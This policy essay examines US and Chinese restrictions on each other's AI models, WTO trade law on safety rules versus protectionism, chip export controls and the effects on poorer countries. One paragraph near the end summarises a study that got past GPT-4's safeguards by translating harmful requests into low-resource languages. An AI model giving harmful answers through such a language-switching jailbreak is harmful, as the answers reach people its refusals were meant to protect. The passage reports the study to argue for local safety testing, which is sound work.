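By early December 2026 the US federal government had restricted Chinese models mainly in its own systems. Its broadest measure was a Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July and published in October, that excludes DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on its models. The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already imposed limits. The Defense Department also bans Chinese models from its systems, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026).

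A government may reasonably be more careful with its own data than it requires companies to be with theirs. Still, the department's stated reasons make part of the July order hard to justify. It cited servers in China, tracking of users and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, none of which affects a copy running on an American contractor's computers. It also said that the models might contain malware, which would affect such a copy. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too. Agencies can request exceptions, but they must apply 60 days ahead and give a compelling justification.

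The order also affects private companies. Many federal contractors must now check whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek in government work, and report any use they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A software company with one federal customer and a thousand private ones might drop DeepSeek altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

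There was no general ban on commercial use. In mid-October Zhou found that the government had not added any Chinese developer to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, though Zhipu was already on it. Two bills would go further than the July order. One would bar the whole federal government from using or buying Chinese models and software that relies on them. The other, section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, would cover ten Chinese companies and any model substantially derived from theirs. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The House committee chairmen also want Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

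US testing policy was easier on the Chinese models than on American ones. In August the White House told US companies that open-weight models would be exempt from its new voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Officials were therefore asking OpenAI and Anthropic to submit their closed models for review, while Moonshot could release its open-weight model Kimi without one. An administration set on protecting the leading American developers would probably not have chosen this arrangement. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both open-weight and closed models.

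Some evidence supports the deterrent effect Ball described. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and built its flagship model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although no law required it to. But Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* notes that SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, had bought Cursor in August. SpaceX would have a reason to replace Kimi even if Washington had said nothing.

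### China's rules for foreign models

China restricts foreign models much more tightly, and did so before the American measures. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its public AI service could influence opinion. The assessment, set out in a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, involves testing the model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, including incitement to overthrow the state. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

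These requirements apply to Chinese developers too, and hundreds of their services have completed the filing. China has not approved any American model, according to MacCarthy. An American company could probably train a model to pass, but it would have to censor political answers at Beijing's direction and explain the censorship to its customers and Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

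Another provision of the 2024 document more closely resembles a trade barrier. It required a company building a public service on somebody else's model to choose one already on file. No American model was on file, so a Chinese start-up couldn't lawfully offer the public a chatbot based on Meta's Llama, even if it ran on Chinese servers and gave the same answers as a domestic one. Testing the finished chatbot would have served the censors' purpose equally well.

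Chinese authorities have enforced the rules loosely. MacCarthy writes that Chinese researchers and companies commonly reach American models through proxies abroad, and that the authorities have tolerated this, though they have punished some resellers. By July 2026 the authorities had begun telling users to uninstall Anthropic's products, citing security flaws that would let the United States watch what users do. MacCarthy expects a wider crackdown and would prefer both governments to test all models the same way.

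The instruction cost Anthropic few official sales, since the company already refuses Chinese customers, but it probably helped Chinese makers of coding tools. The security reason is at least plausible, because a Chinese engineer who uses Claude sends code to servers controlled by Anthropic, an American company subject to American courts. Beijing's security case against Claude is stronger than Washington's case against a copy of Qwen on a server in the United States.

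## How trade law separates safety rules from protection

Washington and Beijing both give security reasons for keeping out each other's models. Trade law has a test for such reasons. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members include the United States, China and the EU, lets governments protect people as strictly as they choose but forbids them to use safety as a disguise for protectionism. When one government complains about another's rule, a panel, usually of three trade specialists, decides whether the rule breaks the WTO's agreements. Panels examine how a rule works and how it affects imports, and seldom try to establish motive, so they deal mainly with the objection's claims about design and effect.

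### The steps of the test

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. A technical barrier to trade is a product rule, standard or test procedure that hinders imports.

A model inside a surgical robot is part of a good, while a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is a service. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, because a company could also deliver them on a disk. Sekine (2024), in a working paper on the EU's AI Act, notes that it is not yet clear whether they count as goods or services, and that the EU sides with the countries that would apply GATS, the WTO's agreement on services. A rule that affects both goods and services can fall under the obligations for each.

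Whether an AI product counts as a good or a service matters because the TBT Agreement applies to every good, while the main GATS duties apply only to services a country has listed in its commitments. At least 77 countries have listed data processing. That might not help a foreign company whose AI diagnoses skin cancer, because a panel could well classify its product as a medical service, which many of those countries did not list.

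| Question | Goods (TBT Agreement) | Services (GATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule treat foreign products worse? | Articles 2.1 and 5.1.1 | Articles II and XVII |
| Does it pursue a legitimate aim? | Article 2.2 | Article XIV |
| Does it restrict trade more than necessary? | Articles 2.2 and 5.1.2 | Articles VI:5 and XIV |
| Does it follow an international standard? | Articles 2.4, 2.5 and 5.4 | Article VI:5 |

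Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement forbids countries from treating imported products worse than "like" products from home or from a third country. Products are alike if they compete closely enough, so Kimi K3 and an American model of similar ability would probably count. A rule that never mentions nationality can still discriminate if it mainly hurts imports. Such a rule is allowed only if the harm comes entirely from a "legitimate regulatory distinction", such as a difference in danger, that the country applies even-handedly. Under GATS, such a distinction doesn't prevent a breach. In a 2016 case about Argentine financial rules, the WTO's Appellate Body held that worse conditions for foreign suppliers are enough for a breach. The country then has to justify its rule under the exceptions in Article XIV.

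The TBT Agreement accepts any legitimate aim, and Article 2.2 gives examples that include national security, human health and safety, and the prevention of deceptive practices. Article XIV of GATS has a closed list of aims, which includes protecting public morals, public order, and life and health. Protecting people from engineered pathogens would qualify under either agreement. Neither lists keeping a national lead in AI, so a rule justified only by that aim would probably fail under both.

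Necessity is usually harder to settle. A panel weighs how much the rule contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade and, for goods, how serious the consequences would be if the country didn't achieve the aim. It also considers whether the country could reasonably have used a measure that restricted trade less and worked as well. Under the TBT Agreement, the complaining country has to prove that the rule restricts trade more than necessary, whereas under Article XIV of GATS, the defending country has to prove that its rule is necessary.

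Article 5.1.2 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade separately limits test procedures, which may be no stricter than the importing country needs for "adequate confidence" that products meet its rules, given the risks if they don't. A country can therefore test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons much more rigorously than it tests a spam filter.

Even a necessary measure fails under Article XIV if the country applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade. The United States lost on this point in 2005, in a case Antigua and Barbuda brought against its laws on online gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals. But another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States couldn't show that it treated foreign companies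 the same way.

### The presumption for international standards

Article 2.4 requires countries to base their product rules on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. In return, Article 2.5 presumes that a rule in accordance with such a standard creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. Under the WTO text, this presumption covers only rules that pursue the aims named in Article 2.2, and the complaining country can rebut it. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) points out that the presumption doesn't apply to test procedures. It also doesn't excuse discrimination, which is a separate breach.

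The presumption is of little use for frontier models so far. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, had published 31 AI standards by August 2024. The one that companies can use for certification, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. A government that based a law on it would still have to decide which dangerous abilities to test for and what score is too high.

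The standards that the signatories of the White House accord plan to write wouldn't qualify as international standards either, because an international standards body has to be open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. The ISO and IEC committee formally meets this condition, but Azevedo notes that an American institute chairs it and that few members come from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. A country that gets its own practice adopted there as an international standard gains a legal advantage over one that has to defend its practice without one.

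### Clove cigarettes

The closest precedent for a safety rule with a suspicious exemption is the US ban on flavoured cigarettes. In 2009 Congress banned flavours including clove, fruit and candy to discourage young people from smoking, but exempted menthol. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO*, menthol cigarettes made up about 26 per cent of the American market and came mainly from American factories. Nearly all clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, which complained to the WTO in 2010.

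Indonesia won under Article 2.1 even though the law didn't mention Indonesia and the United States had a good reason to reduce youth smoking. The Appellate Body first found that clove and menthol cigarettes were like products. The United States had argued that people smoke menthol cigarettes mostly to satisfy an addiction and clove cigarettes mostly for pleasure. The Appellate Body answered that both kinds contain nicotine and have a flavour that hides the harshness of the smoke, so people can smoke either kind for both reasons. It was enough that young smokers saw them as substitutes, even if many adults didn't.

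The Appellate Body then examined whether a legitimate distinction explained the harm to Indonesian producers. The United States had confirmed to the panel that the other banned flavours had only a small share of the market, so the cost of the law fell largely on Indonesia (WTO, *United States*, 2012). The United States said that banning menthol would send millions of addicted smokers to the health service and create a black market. The Appellate Body doubted both predictions, because those smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes. More importantly, menthol also makes smoking easier to start, which was the reason Congress gave for banning the other flavours.

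Indonesia lost its other main claim, that the ban restricted trade more than necessary. The panel found that Indonesia had not proved either that the ban would make no material contribution to reducing youth smoking or that a less restrictive measure would work as well. The ban on clove cigarettes was therefore acceptable in itself. The breach came from the exemption for menthol cigarettes, and the United States could have fixed it by banning those too.

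The United States neither banned menthol cigarettes at the federal level nor lifted its ban on clove cigarettes. It settled with Indonesia while the two governments were negotiating remedies and promised, among other things, not to discriminate arbitrarily against Indonesian cigars, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States*.

Indonesia also won a smaller point about timing. The law took effect three months after Congress passed it, but the TBT Agreement requires a "reasonable interval", normally at least six months, so that foreign producers can adapt. The agreement makes an exception for urgent problems of safety or national security. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in an AI model already on sale could probably use this exception, but a government that has debated a testing law for two years would find that harder.

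### Two testing rules

Suppose one country requires a test of every model that scores above 60 on a standard measure of help with biological weapons. Another requires the same test only for models from China and Russia, whatever they score.

The first rule should pass, even if most of the models above 60 are foreign. The threshold is based on danger, the aim is legitimate, and a rival would struggle to name a milder measure that worked as well. A panel would become suspicious if the leading domestic model scored 59 and the government couldn't explain why it had chosen 60. It would also object to an exemption for equally dangerous domestic models, as a panel did to the exemption for menthol.

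An exemption for companies with low sales could cause the same problem, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. If every domestic developer fell below the revenue threshold and every foreign one above it, the rule would resemble the clove ban. California's threshold of $500 million is much less vulnerable, since many of the companies above it are American.

The country also has to test foreign models as promptly as domestic ones (Article 5.2.1). Under Article 6.1, it must accept results from another country's laboratories whenever possible, provided it is satisfied that those results are as reliable as its own. If a model had already passed the tests in Britain, for example, the country would need a reason to distrust the British results before making the developer repeat the tests.

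The rule for named countries treats a Chinese model with a score of 20 worse than an American one with a score of 80, which is the opposite of what its safety purpose requires. It therefore appears to breach Articles 2.1 and 5.1.1, and Article II of GATS if the model is a service.

The government could reply that the models aren't in a comparable situation. Article 5.1.1, which covers access to testing, requires equal treatment only where they are. The Korean trade official 고 (2026) explains in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the Appellate Body, in a dispute over Russian certification of railway equipment, held that the comparison should consider whether the regulator can verify that a product complies. If China refused to let foreign inspectors see how a model was trained, an importing country might have grounds for a more demanding test.

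The government would do better to write this reason into the rule. It could require extra tests of any model whose developer refuses inspection or whose host country can compel access to users' data. Chinese models might still face most of the extra tests, but a Chinese developer could avoid them by opening its records or hosting its model abroad. An American developer that refused inspection would also face them.

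Some measures avoid the test because they apply only to government purchasing. The TBT Agreement excludes specifications for a government's own purchases, and GATS largely exempts public procurement. A separate agreement covers procurement, but China hasn't joined it. The US order that removed DeepSeek from federal agencies is therefore much safer under trade law than a ban on commercial use would be.

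### What analysts conclude about the EU AI Act

The EU notified a draft of its AI Act to the WTO's TBT committee in November 2021, which suggests it regards at least part of the Act as a rule for goods. According to Azevedo, the notification described the Act as limited to the minimum requirements necessary to protect safety and fundamental rights. No panel has ruled on the Act, so the published analyses are predictions, and they disagree.

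Sekine concludes that the Act can be consistent with WTO rules, but this rests partly on an assumption that the Act doesn't discriminate. Sekine acknowledges that a rule that looks neutral can still discriminate in practice, which is how the United States lost the clove case. The Act may also breach the duty in Article XVI of GATS not to limit the number of suppliers if it keeps an AI service off the European market entirely. The EU would then have to rely on the exceptions in Article XIV, and Sekine regards necessity as the greatest obstacle because exclusion from the market is so restrictive.

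Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that the EU AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI could conflict with both agreements. One ban covers social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse on that basis. If a country challenged this ban, the EU could invoke the public morals exception, which WTO judges have interpreted generously.

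The Korean analysis finds that the Act's test procedures could be compatible with trade law but also have considerable potential to conflict with it. Product testing assumes that a toaster on sale is the same as the one that passed the test, but an AI system may change every month. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". European regulators would be demanding more than adequate confidence requires if they applied this to trivial updates, but the original test would give no confidence after large changes that they ignored.

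고 also sees a conflict between the duty to protect trade secrets and European testing bodies' power to demand access to a trained model and its parameters. This affects a limited number of companies, because most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

These analyses mostly concern high-risk and prohibited systems, where the Act resembles older European law on machinery and toys. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski, 2025) points out that the rules for general-purpose models came later in the drafting and depart from that framework. The most likely complaint about these rules concerns the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Only one of the 12 developers above it is European, by the count Nagrath cites.

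The EU would answer that the amount of computing is a rough sign of danger and that the threshold applies to everyone. A complainant could reply that a European model just below the threshold may be as capable as an American one above it. The Act lets the European Commission place such a model under the stricter rules anyway. The complaint would look stronger if the Commission never did this to capable European models, since doing so would be good evidence of even-handedness.

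### Complaints about European rules

China has repeatedly questioned the AI Act in the TBT committee, where governments can raise concerns without starting a formal dispute. In March 2022 it asked the EU to narrow the definition of an AI system and to stop regulators from demanding source code. The EU answered that a broad definition would remain usable as technology changed and that it had taken into account a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It said regulators would see source code only after a reasoned request and only when they needed it to check a high-risk system. China later objected to the size of the fines, and the EU replied that they were modelled on its data protection law.

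China also complained that nobody could meet the draft's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete". The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Many others criticized the requirement too, so the change wasn't due to China alone, but it shows that countries can use the committee to raise a problem while a government still has time to correct it.

American complaints have been broader and more forceful. President Trump wrote in August 2025 that foreign digital taxes and rules for online services and markets were meant to harm or discriminate against American technology. He threatened the countries responsible with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminatory lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives, and named European companies that might face retaliation, including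 the AI developer Mistral. The Commission replied that its rules apply equally to all companies operating in the EU, and that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its market.

The Commission's first reply is incomplete, because rules that apply equally to everyone can still discriminate in practice. But showing that American companies pay most of the fines would not be enough to prove discrimination, because those companies dominate many of these markets. By threatening tariffs, the United States avoided having to prove its case, even though WTO rules require members to use the dispute system before they retaliate for a breach.

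*Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards*, a 2023 paper from the American think tank ITIF, criticizes the "common specifications" that the European Commission can write itself when it considers existing standards unsatisfactory. ITIF argues that the Commission could set an impossible deadline for the European standards bodies, declare them late and then impose specifications written in private. It calls this a breach of the EU's WTO commitments and an attempt to give European firms an advantage.

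The deadline did prove unrealistic, and the standards bodies missed it in 2025. But ITIF was writing about a draft, and the final Act describes common specifications as an exceptional fallback. It requires the Commission to repeal them once it has published the reference to a suitable European standard. A provider can also ignore them if it shows that its own solution meets the Act's requirements at least as well, so they aren't strictly mandatory.

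ITIF also says that values belong in regulation and that technical standards don't contain them. This is true of Wi-Fi standards, since devices either connect or don't, but much less true of a standard for how much bias a hiring tool may show, because countries disagree about what counts as bias. The EU can therefore argue that an international standard is inappropriate for the EU's purpose, an argument that both Article 2.4 and the matching rule for test procedures allow. ITIF's suspicion would be reasonable if the EU used this argument to reject an international method for measuring a model's hacking ability, because values have little bearing on that measurement.

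### The security exception

The security exception in trade treaties lets a state depart from its treaty obligations in order to protect its essential security interests. For goods, the exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and for services it is Article XIV *bis* of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It covers action that a state "considers necessary" in certain circumstances, which include an "emergency in international relations" and trade that supplies a military establishment. Governments long disagreed about whether a dispute panel could question a state's use of the exception.

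In 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether a state alone can decide when the security exception applies, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted road and rail traffic from Ukraine across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that only Russia could judge its own security needs, and the United States, though not a party to the dispute, supported that reading. The panel rejected it and held that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact. It said that political or economic differences aren't enough and that there must be something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability. A state has more freedom to define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least a plausible way to protect them.

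Russia won anyway. Its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014, and restricting traffic across the border was a plausible response.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The United States had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium in 2018, arguing that imports were weakening industries it needed for defence. The panels found that a worldwide surplus of steelmaking capacity, however damaging, was not an emergency in international relations. The American government replied that the WTO had no authority to review national security decisions and that the rulings would not lead it to remove the tariffs.

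The exception would be of little use in defending the AI Act. Sekine thinks the EU could hardly claim an emergency in peacetime, although other parts of Article XIV *bis* might cover restrictions with a military purpose. A government that banned all Chinese models from commercial use would have the same difficulty, unless its relations with China had badly deteriorated.

### China's complaint about chip controls

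On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, China asked the WTO for consultations with the United States over the chip controls introduced that October. Article XI of GATT prohibits restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and similar charges, and China argued that a licence officials normally refuse is a restriction. The United States answered that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss them.

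The United States would have a better defence for restricting advanced chips than it had for steel, because the chips have military uses and the exception covers goods that supply a military establishment even indirectly. That argument is stronger for a chip going to a Chinese weapons laboratory than for one that will run a shopping assistant, though the United States could say that it has no way to keep the two apart. It could instead claim an emergency, but another panel ruled in December 2022, in a dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, that an emergency means a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The United States would then have to explain why it still trades so much with China.

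The 25 per cent fee on H200 sales further weakens the American position, because a panel would ask what the fee has to do with security. It weakens the case for controls on the better Blackwell chips much less, because the United States has not offered to license those chips on the same terms.

No WTO panel has considered any of this. China could have requested one after 60 days, but in 2025 the WTO still listed the dispute as in consultations. China may have little interest in winning, because it restricts exports of rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need, and a narrow ruling on the security exception would count against those controls too.

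Restrictions on access to hosted models are even harder to challenge. GATS has no general ban on export restrictions comparable to Article XI, because its duties concern how countries treat foreign suppliers, not foreign customers. When the United States cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, Canada and France would have had little basis for a complaint under WTO law, however unfair they thought the order.

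### No working appeal body

A government that loses before a WTO panel can now block the ruling by appealing it. A panel's report doesn't become binding while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The United States used this method to block the steel rulings in January 2023.

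This makes the security exception much more useful to a government with a weak case. It can ban a foreign model, call the ban a security measure, and appeal if it loses the dispute. The ban then stays in place, and the complaining country doesn't get permission to retaliate.

The procedure was slow even when the complaint succeeded. Indonesia requested consultations in April 2010, the Appellate Body rejected the American appeal in April 2012, and the United States then had until July 2013 to comply. WTO remedies generally don't compensate exporters for past losses. A cigarette maker might be able to wait three years for its market to reopen, but by then an AI developer would have replaced its model and lost its customers to competitors.

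In 2020 the EU, China and several other members got round the missing appeal body by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. The EU won such an arbitration against China over patent litigation in July 2025. A Chinese complaint about the AI Act could therefore end in a binding ruling. The United States hasn't joined the arrangement, so it could still block a ruling against its chip controls, and China could block a ruling that the United States won against Chinese rules for foreign models.

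## What the rules do to countries without frontier developers

Trade law mainly helps governments whose companies have something to export. A country with no frontier developer is still affected by other countries' rules, but it has no models that a foreign testing law could exclude, and WTO law gives it no practical way to make another country sell it chips or access to a model.

China and many developing countries object that rules made now would freeze the present ranking of countries in AI. Xin Qiang of Fudan University says AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages", according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, makes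 the milder complaint that developed countries set standards first, which raises compliance costs for latecomers who had little influence over the decisions.

Whether a rule freezes the ranking of developers depends on what it limits. Suppose three developers' best models score 100, 60 and 10 on some measure of capability. If every developer has to stop improving its models, the gaps stay the same for as long as the rule lasts. If nobody may exceed 100, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. If the rule cuts off chips to everyone except the leader, the gaps grow. A requirement to test any model that scores above 80 hardly affects the ranking, but the developer at 60 will soon have to pay for tests that the leader didn't face when it passed 80.

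### Kicking away the ladder

The economist Ha-Joon Chang describes this kind of grievance in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), where he argues that rich countries developed using policies they now tell poor countries to give up. Britain's average tariff on manufactured goods was about 45 to 55 per cent in 1820, and American tariffs were mostly between 35 and 50 per cent from then until the 1930s. Switzerland had no patent law until 1888, so its firms could copy foreign inventions. The title comes from Friedrich List, a German economist who complained in 1841 that Britain had climbed to the top using tariffs and then recommended free trade to everyone below.

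Economists dispute how much these policies helped. Douglas Irwin objected in a review that Chang studied countries that became rich and didn't check whether countries that stayed poor had used the same policies.

Chang's argument fits AI in some ways. American developers trained their models on books and websites without asking the authors, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The same developers now object when Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. They also released their early models without compulsory tests and bought as many chips as they could afford. Chang's closest parallel to the chip controls is a British ban on exporting certain machinery, which lasted until 1842.

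The comparison with tariffs fits safety testing badly. A tariff on cloth mostly costs the country's own consumers, whereas a developer that doesn't test whether its model can help someone make biological weapons endangers people everywhere. The leading developers skipped that test in 2020 because their models were too weak to need it. Rich countries could also give up tariffs with little loss once their industries were strong, but a testing rule applies to the leading developer's next model, which is the one most likely to fail.

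Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most countries, such as Bolivia, would not develop one even if every AI rule were abolished. The argument that rules keep countries from catching up is strongest for those with some prospect of doing so, such as India, and for rules that restrict what they need to do it, mainly chips and open-weight models.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

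The closest precedent for a safety rule with two classes of member is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It counts as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material. India first tested a device in 1974, after the cutoff, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. It has always called the treaty discriminatory and has never signed.

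In return, the treaty promised three things to countries without nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article V offered them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

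Countries without nuclear weapons received some of the promised benefits. The IAEA has helped many of them with cancer treatment and crop breeding, and some bought reactors, but no canals were dug with nuclear explosives. After India tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Many developing countries considered this a breach of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the group allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, giving it much of what other countries had given up weapons to obtain. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have them.

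Most members stayed anyway. A government that doesn't want a bomb gains if inspectors can confirm that its neighbours aren't building one. Argentina and Brazil denounced the treaty for decades, but they agreed to inspect each other in 1991 and joined it later that decade. West Germany and Japan had American protection. Leaving would also have raised suspicion and invited sanctions. In the treaty's first 55 years, only North Korea announced that it was leaving.

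These reasons apply poorly to AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects a country without nuclear weapons largely because other such countries also agree not to build them. Kenya's neighbours couldn't build a frontier model with or without a treaty, so their promise not to would do little to protect Kenya. Kenya needs restraint from American and Chinese developers, but restraint by the strongest members is the part of the nuclear treaty that has been honoured least. Peaceful uses are also harder to separate from harmful ones in AI, because the same model can repair a hospital's software and help someone attack it.

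The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons thereby lost their best means of pressing for disarmament, which was the threat to let the treaty lapse. A country joining an AI treaty would therefore be wise to ask for benefits that arrive along with its obligations, such as the Montreal Protocol's fund, which helped developing countries pay to replace CFCs.

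### Who pays and who benefits

Access to chips was very unequal before export controls. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study that found large public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which had specialised AI chips. The study calls countries with chips for training models the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running them the "Compute South", and those with neither the "Compute Desert". Limits on chip exports make little immediate difference to countries in the Compute Desert.

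Zeng and colleagues report that AI chips cost 10 to 30 times as much in African countries as in developed countries, relative to income per person. Most of this gap comes from differences in income, which ending export controls would not change. Kenya's income per person is about a fortieth of the American figure, so a chip sold at the same price in both countries would cost about 40 times as much in Kenya by this measure.

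Testing rules should hardly affect what people in these countries pay for AI. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue passes a $5 million testing bill on to its customers, a $20 subscription goes up by one cent. Losing open-weight models would cost people far more, since closed models are over five times as expensive per token, based on averages from Menlo Ventures.

Countries that can wait can also get the same capabilities later at a much lower price. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A school that needs a competent tutor, for example, can use last year's model for very little. But Gomes points out that cheap access to a foreign service doesn't enable a country to train a model or adapt one to its own languages and laws.

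Open weights also make independent testing easier. A health ministry can test an open-weight model on its own computers without asking permission. It can only send questions to a closed model, which the developer may change after the test. Local tests matter because a model's safeguards may work badly in languages its developer neglected. In a 2023 experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. By trying several of these languages, they got harmful answers to 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is now out of date, but a ministry in Paraguay still can't assume that a newer model is safe in Guarani just because it passed a test in English.

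Few of these countries have a say in which tests developers run. The network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in 2024 had one African founding member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. Zeng and colleagues cite a United Nations count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives, which showed that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Only G7 members could have joined all seven, because one was a statement by G7 ministers, but that doesn't explain why 118 countries had joined none. The UN has since created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all its members, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the Dialogue cannot produce binding rules.

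Protection from harm that starts abroad is the easiest benefit for these countries to get. If an American or Chinese law stops the release of a model that could design a pathogen, people in Kenya are safer without Kenya spending anything. Rules that restrict access don't always protect them. When the United States let American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 for cyber defence again in June 2026, foreign operators had to wait, although hackers could attack them just as easily.

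### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published a rule on the worldwide diffusion of AI that sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Second | About 150 countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Poland | A standard limit equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s per country until the end of 2027 |
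| Third | About two dozen countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

The limits on second-tier countries had several exceptions. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's limit. Companies that met American security requirements could get many more. A cloud company from a first-tier country could place up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one second-tier country, but an American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but not of open-weight models.

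Part of this fits the stated concern about smuggling and theft. The exemption for small orders meant that a university in Ghana could buy what it needed, while a company that wanted tens of thousands of chips had to show that it could guard them. The requirement to keep half of a company's computing at home fits less well, and looks more like a policy to keep the industry in the United States. American officials could argue that a data centre in Texas is easier for them to protect than one in Brazil, but that wouldn't justify limiting computing in Japan.

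The limits also did not vary with population. The standard allowance came to one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 27 in Estonia. Both countries were in the second tier, along with 16 other EU members, even though chips can move to Estonia from Germany, a first-tier country, without passing through customs.

Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at Nasscom, India's software industry association, accepted controls on China and on countries shown to be helping China evade them. He objected to restricting nearly three-quarters of the world's population on what he considered speculation. He argued that India was a strategic partner of the United States and a fellow member of the Quad, along with Japan and Australia. He proposed that the United States offer chips in return for cooperation on safety. Some of his other proposed conditions, such as duty-free access for American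 AI products, have nothing to do with safety and would make the exchange an ordinary trade deal.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The limits never took effect, so nobody can measure what they would have done. They would probably have mattered most to countries with large plans for data centres, such as India and the Gulf states. Most African countries were unlikely to reach the limits by 2027.

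Individual deals replaced the tiers. President Trump visited the Gulf that same week and announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The United States relaxed its limits for the UAE again after the UAE gave support in the conflict with Iran, according to a July 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

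Military support is a strategic reason for supplying chips, but it doesn't show whether a data centre can keep them secure. The deals suit countries that can offer money, energy or military bases. Kenya might have done better under a published rule, even one that put it in the second tier, because it would at least have known what it had to do to get more chips.

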